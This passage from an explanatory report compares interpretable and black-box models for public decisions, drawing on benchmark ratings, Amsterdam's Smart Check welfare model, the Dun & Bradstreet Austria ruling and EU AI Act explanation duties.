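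| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 1,411 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | 1,254 |
| Linear model | 919 | 988 |

The explainable boosting machine, a generalized additive model, trailed the leader by 277 rating points in 2025 and 703 in 2026. With those gaps, it would win about 17% of comparisons against the 2025 leader and 2% against the 2026 one. The set of competing methods also changed, which affects the ratings, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase. The explainable boosting machine did not fall further behind LightGBM, so the gap grew because the best black boxes improved.

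The additive model also rates above a tuned random forest, which had 1,173 points in October 2026. A district that replaced its random forest with an additive model would therefore have a better than even chance of gaining accuracy.

Readable models face competition from foundation models even on small datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives separate ratings for the 36 TabArena datasets with 500 to 10,000 training records, a range that would include the Portuguese school data. On these datasets, the foundation model EXAONE-Tabular scored 1,708, and a tuned version of CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 1,337.

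Elo counts wins without regard to their size. TabArena also measures how much lower the best method's error is than a given model's on each dataset. For the additive model, this gap averaged 14.4% in June 2025 and 20.6% in October 2026. If error is 1 minus AUC and the additive model has an AUC of 0.900, a method with 20.6% less error has an AUC of 0.921. A district filling 250 places might or might not notice that difference.

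The type of prediction also matters. Cheng, Gao and colleagues report ratings from a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which has 98 datasets for predicting categories and 44 for predicting amounts. For categories, a tuned linear model (949) was about level with a tuned random forest (962), though both were far behind the leading foundation model (1,405). For amounts, the linear model was well behind the forest, at 793 against 924. A linear model thus falls less far behind a forest when predicting a category, such as whether a pupil will fail, than when predicting an amount, such as a house's sale price.

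On some data about people, interpretable models are nearly as accurate as black-box ones. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used the answers of 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Two interpretable models, the explainable boosting machine and logistic regression, had AUCs of 0.8430 and 0.8405, compared with 0.8440 for the better of two foundation models. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant.

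The two foundation models tested were not the strongest available, and both rate close to the additive model on TabArena. But CatBoost, which rates well above the additive model on TabArena, beat it by only 0.0009 in the health survey. This suggests that no model could predict much better than the additive model from the survey answers.

The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. The first version of the data included a chest scan and a diagnosis of angina or heart disease, which can follow from a heart attack and so reveal that the person had one. Removing these inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the spread among the ten models. If a company offers the district a black box with impressive accuracy, comparing that accuracy with that of the district's own formula means little unless both use the same inputs.

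Some researchers want to make foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single step. A counsellor could read these curves like those of any other additive model, with the same risk of misreading them.

A district that prefers a readable model can still compare it with a foundation model. It could have both predict last year's results from earlier records, then count how many failing pupils each ranks in its top 250. If the foundation model finds three more, the district loses little by keeping its formula, but if it finds thirty more, the district needs a good reason for keeping it that it can give those pupils' parents.

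## What caseworkers, auditors and affected people need from a model

Most of the experiments described so far put participants in the role of a staff member at a screen. Other people also have to understand a public decision, and they each have different questions about it. A developer has to find the model's errors, a manager has to decide whether to use it, and an auditor has to check it. The person affected may want to appeal, and a judge may have to rule on the appeal.

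### Five uses of an explanation

Amarasinghe and colleagues identify five uses of explanations in policy work. They illustrate these with a model that police departments use to pick out officers at risk of misconduct, so that the departments can offer those officers counselling, training or different duties.

| Use | Who needs the explanation | Police example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Developers | The model relies on the result of an inquiry that nobody would know at the time of the prediction |
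| Deciding whether to adopt the model | Senior officials and regulators | A ranking officer sees that a long record of investigations raises the score |
| Deciding whether to act on a case | Caseworkers | Internal affairs staff override a score that depends on irrelevant facts |
| Choosing the kind of help | Caseworkers | A run of high-stress call-outs suggests changing an officer's duties |
| Appealing or changing the outcome | The affected person | The officer finds a mistake in the data |

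Developers and senior officials can use both global and local explanations, while the other three uses require local ones. A readable model can supply both kinds, but an agency with a black box needs a separate method for each.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also rated the evidence for each approach from one to three stars. Readable models got the same rating as local post-hoc explanations for every use. Both got two stars for finding errors and for appeals, and one star for the rest. No approach got three stars, which were reserved for methods that tests had shown to help people achieve better results.

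Readable models also take more preparation, because developers must choose the inputs carefully. Policy data often combine sources such as jail bookings, ambulance call-outs and mental-health records, each counted over several periods. Developers can compress such data into statistical blends of many inputs, but a police commander would learn nothing from hearing that a blend had raised an officer's score.

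Some of the information people need isn't in a model's formula or a SHAP chart. A caseworker may want to know how unusual a case is among the training records, so she can judge whether the score is reliable. She may also want to know what the agency did for similar people before, so she can choose between kinds of help.

### One refused claim

An invented city uses a formula to decide which benefit claims to investigate:

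risk score = 0.10 + 0.08 × addresses in the past two years + 0.15 if the city stopped an earlier benefit + 0.02 × savings in thousands of euros

The city investigates claims that score 0.50 or more. Carla's record shows four addresses, one stopped benefit and savings of €1,000, so her score is 0.10 + 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.59. An investigator asks for her bank statements, finds that her sister pays her €200 a month, counts the money as income and refuses the claim.

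The city has made two mistakes. Carla has had only two addresses, but the register lists each of them twice, with different spellings. With the right number of addresses, her score would have been 0.43 and nobody would have investigated her. The city also counted her sister's payments as income, but her sister is repaying a loan.

The caseworker who sees the score has to decide whether the claim needs investigating. It would help her to know that the addresses contributed most to the score, because she could then check them against the file. A SHAP chart for a random forest could show her the same input. Like the child-welfare screeners in Colorado, she may otherwise care little about how the model works.

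Carla needs to know why the city refused her and which facts it used, so that she can correct any errors. The formula explains why the city investigated her but not why it refused her. The refusal depended on what the investigator thought about the payments, which aren't among the formula's inputs.

An auditor has to examine more cases than Carla's to find out whether the city applied the same rule to everyone, whether the rule picks out the right claims to investigate, and whether some groups face more needless investigations than others. If Carla appeals, the judge has to decide whether the city had its facts right, whether it acted lawfully, and whether the reasons it gives in court are the ones it acted on.

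### What an auditor can verify

Auditing provides the strongest argument that a model's form matters even if readable models don't improve staff's test results. If the city publishes its formula and gives an auditor the records of 10,000 claims, she can recalculate every score. If 30 don't match, she knows something other than the published formula affected those scores, such as a manual change or a programming error.

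The auditor can also prove how the formula will treat future claims. Six addresses in two years give a score of at least 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.58, because nothing else in the formula can lower it. The city will therefore investigate everyone with that many addresses. That could include people who have left a violent partner or have nowhere permanent to live. The auditor can raise this before the city investigates any of them.

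An auditor couldn't use a stack of SHAP charts to establish how a city's black-box model treats claims in general, because each chart explains a single claim. If the city gave her a simpler model that imitates the black box, she would face the fidelity problem Rudin describes, since the simpler model may not always match the original.

Part of this argument, however, concerns access to the model rather than its form. An auditor who can run the city's forest can recalculate every score and test invented claims. If a model of any kind used only 15 yes-or-no inputs, she could test all 32,768 (2^15) possible claims. But most policy models include inputs with many possible values, such as savings, so she could usually test only a sample. A readable model therefore helps most when she wants a guarantee that covers every possible case. It also helps people who have the formula but no access to the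 city's computers, as is likely for journalists and claimants' lawyers.

The exact check covers only how the city calculates its scores. To find out whether the scores are right or fair, the auditor needs to know what investigators found and which groups the claimants belonged to.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a readable model for almost the same task and let outsiders examine it. The model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworkers' job of choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a higher share of them. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review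 and the newspaper Trouw.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves people can read one input at a time. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for them.

Leaving these facts out did not make the model fair. The methodology that accompanies the investigation, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives these results for the first version:

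| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

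It could not have equalised all four. The published percentages imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. It would then have flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and about 38% of the non-Dutch ones, because such applicants made up 53% of the Dutch group but only 40% of the non-Dutch group. A model could avoid such a gap only if it wrongly flagged no one.

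To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which investigators had found a problem counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases without a problem, they did the reverse. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

The city then tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register.) This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The city official in charge of social affairs announced the end of the pilot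 in late November 2023.

The reversal may be partly due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 200 people from a pool with equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean about 110 women and 90 men. An unbiased model would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The excess of flags has a clearer cause, based on the investigators' published figures. More than half of the past cases used for training had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city set the cut-off score too low and could have fixed the problem by raising it.

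Neither problem came from the type of model. A black box trained on the same records could have had both, so the case isn't evidence that readable models perform badly. It does show that an auditor can learn little about a model's fairness by reading it. Nationality was not an input, so none of the 15 curves could have shown the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city and the journalists found the gap by comparing the model's flags with investigators' later conclusions, a method that would also work on a random forest.

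The model's openness did let the journalists make up an applicant and see exactly how each fact changed the score. But privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals for much of the evidence about the model's effects. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

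Public descriptions can also go out of date. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still writes that the model can judge better than a member of staff which applications are worth investigating.

The people the model would have scored objected to more than how it worked. The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Members wanted to know whether the system would help them. The developers dropped several inputs, including age, at their urging. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that a clearer display would not have answered.

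Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Caseworkers can't publish their judgment as a formula, so auditors can check their decisions only by the results.

### When a formula doesn't help the claimant

An auditor and a claimant can need different things from the same model. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to pay.

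CK asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit. The explanation did not match the result, which is the kind of failure Rudin worries about, and CK had no way to check it.

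An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the city authority that had to enforce the ruling refused to act. When she challenged that refusal, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information.

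This is close to what an auditor would request, and the Vienna court thought CK needed at least this much to check the agency's account. The Court of Justice took a different view. It ruled in February 2025 that a company can't meet its duty through "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or through a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

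The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complicated the calculation, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

For Carla, such an explanation could be short: "We counted four addresses in two years. With two, we would not have investigated your claim." She would see the mistake at once. The city could write this letter whether its model was a simple formula or a random forest.

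The ruling doesn't favour black boxes, though. The Court objected to handing over a *complex* formula and didn't consider whether a four-line points score would be intelligible. In the French loan experiment, people who saw a points score were better at saying what would change the outcome than people who saw a counterfactual explanation. The Court also required an account of the procedure "actually applied". A company that explains its black box with a simpler imitation might struggle to show that it has met this requirement, but the Court didn't decide that question.

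On trade secrets, the Court distinguished what the affected person needs from what a verifier needs. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A judge hearing Carla's case could therefore examine a secret formula even if Carla never saw it. The judge might still need an expert to interpret it, as the court in Vienna did.

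*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) also suggests that people value reasons more than access to the algorithm. In its experiment, participants considered a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased their trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, although the effects were not consistent across the two situations. The experiment measured trust, not understanding. CK's case shows why someone other than the claimant also has to be able to check the reason.

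### Duties that apply now and duties that wait

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that judge eligibility for public benefits. Two of its articles deal with explanation, and neither requires an agency to use a readable model.

The first concerns the agency as a user of the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. An auditor of Smart Check would have most wanted the figures for particular groups. Article 13 does not directly entitle people like Carla to anything.

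According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. In Carla's case, the city would have to explain why its formula flagged her and why the investigator refused her claim.

The GDPR right that CK used is narrower than Article 86 in one respect, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Amsterdam stated in its register entry that Smart Check involved no automated decision-making, since several employees reviewed each flagged application. A city can't always use that argument, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a company relies heavily on it. Article 86 avoids the dispute by also covering decisions that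 people make based on a system's output.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed part of the EU AI Act, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Duty | Owed to | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining automated decisions (GDPR) | The affected person | Already applies |
| Explaining decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86) | The affected person | 2 August 2026 |
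| Making high-risk systems interpretable to their users (Article 13) | The agency | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Bringing public authorities' older high-risk systems into line | Both | 2 August 2030 |

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in a later chapter and kept its original date, but the right to an explanation may be weaker in practice than that date suggests. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed, so an agency could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk before December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by the 2030 deadline. On one reading, a welfare office with an older model would not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation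 until that deadline. No court seems to have settled either point.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the new right will add. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical impact may be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide one. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, is more hopeful in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), but insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An agency that tested its explanations only on its own staff would not know whether they enabled affected people to do so.

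Since 2019, the Canadian Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to give affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official. Departments must also keep the right to access and test proprietary systems for audits. Like the EU, Canada doesn't prescribe a type of model.

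If Carla lived in the EU and complained today, her safest claim would rest on her older rights under the GDPR to see the personal data an organisation holds about her and have mistakes corrected. These rights apply whatever kind of model the organisation uses. She could use them to find the duplicated addresses, but she might not think a misspelt street name worth correcting unless somebody told her that it had led to the investigation.
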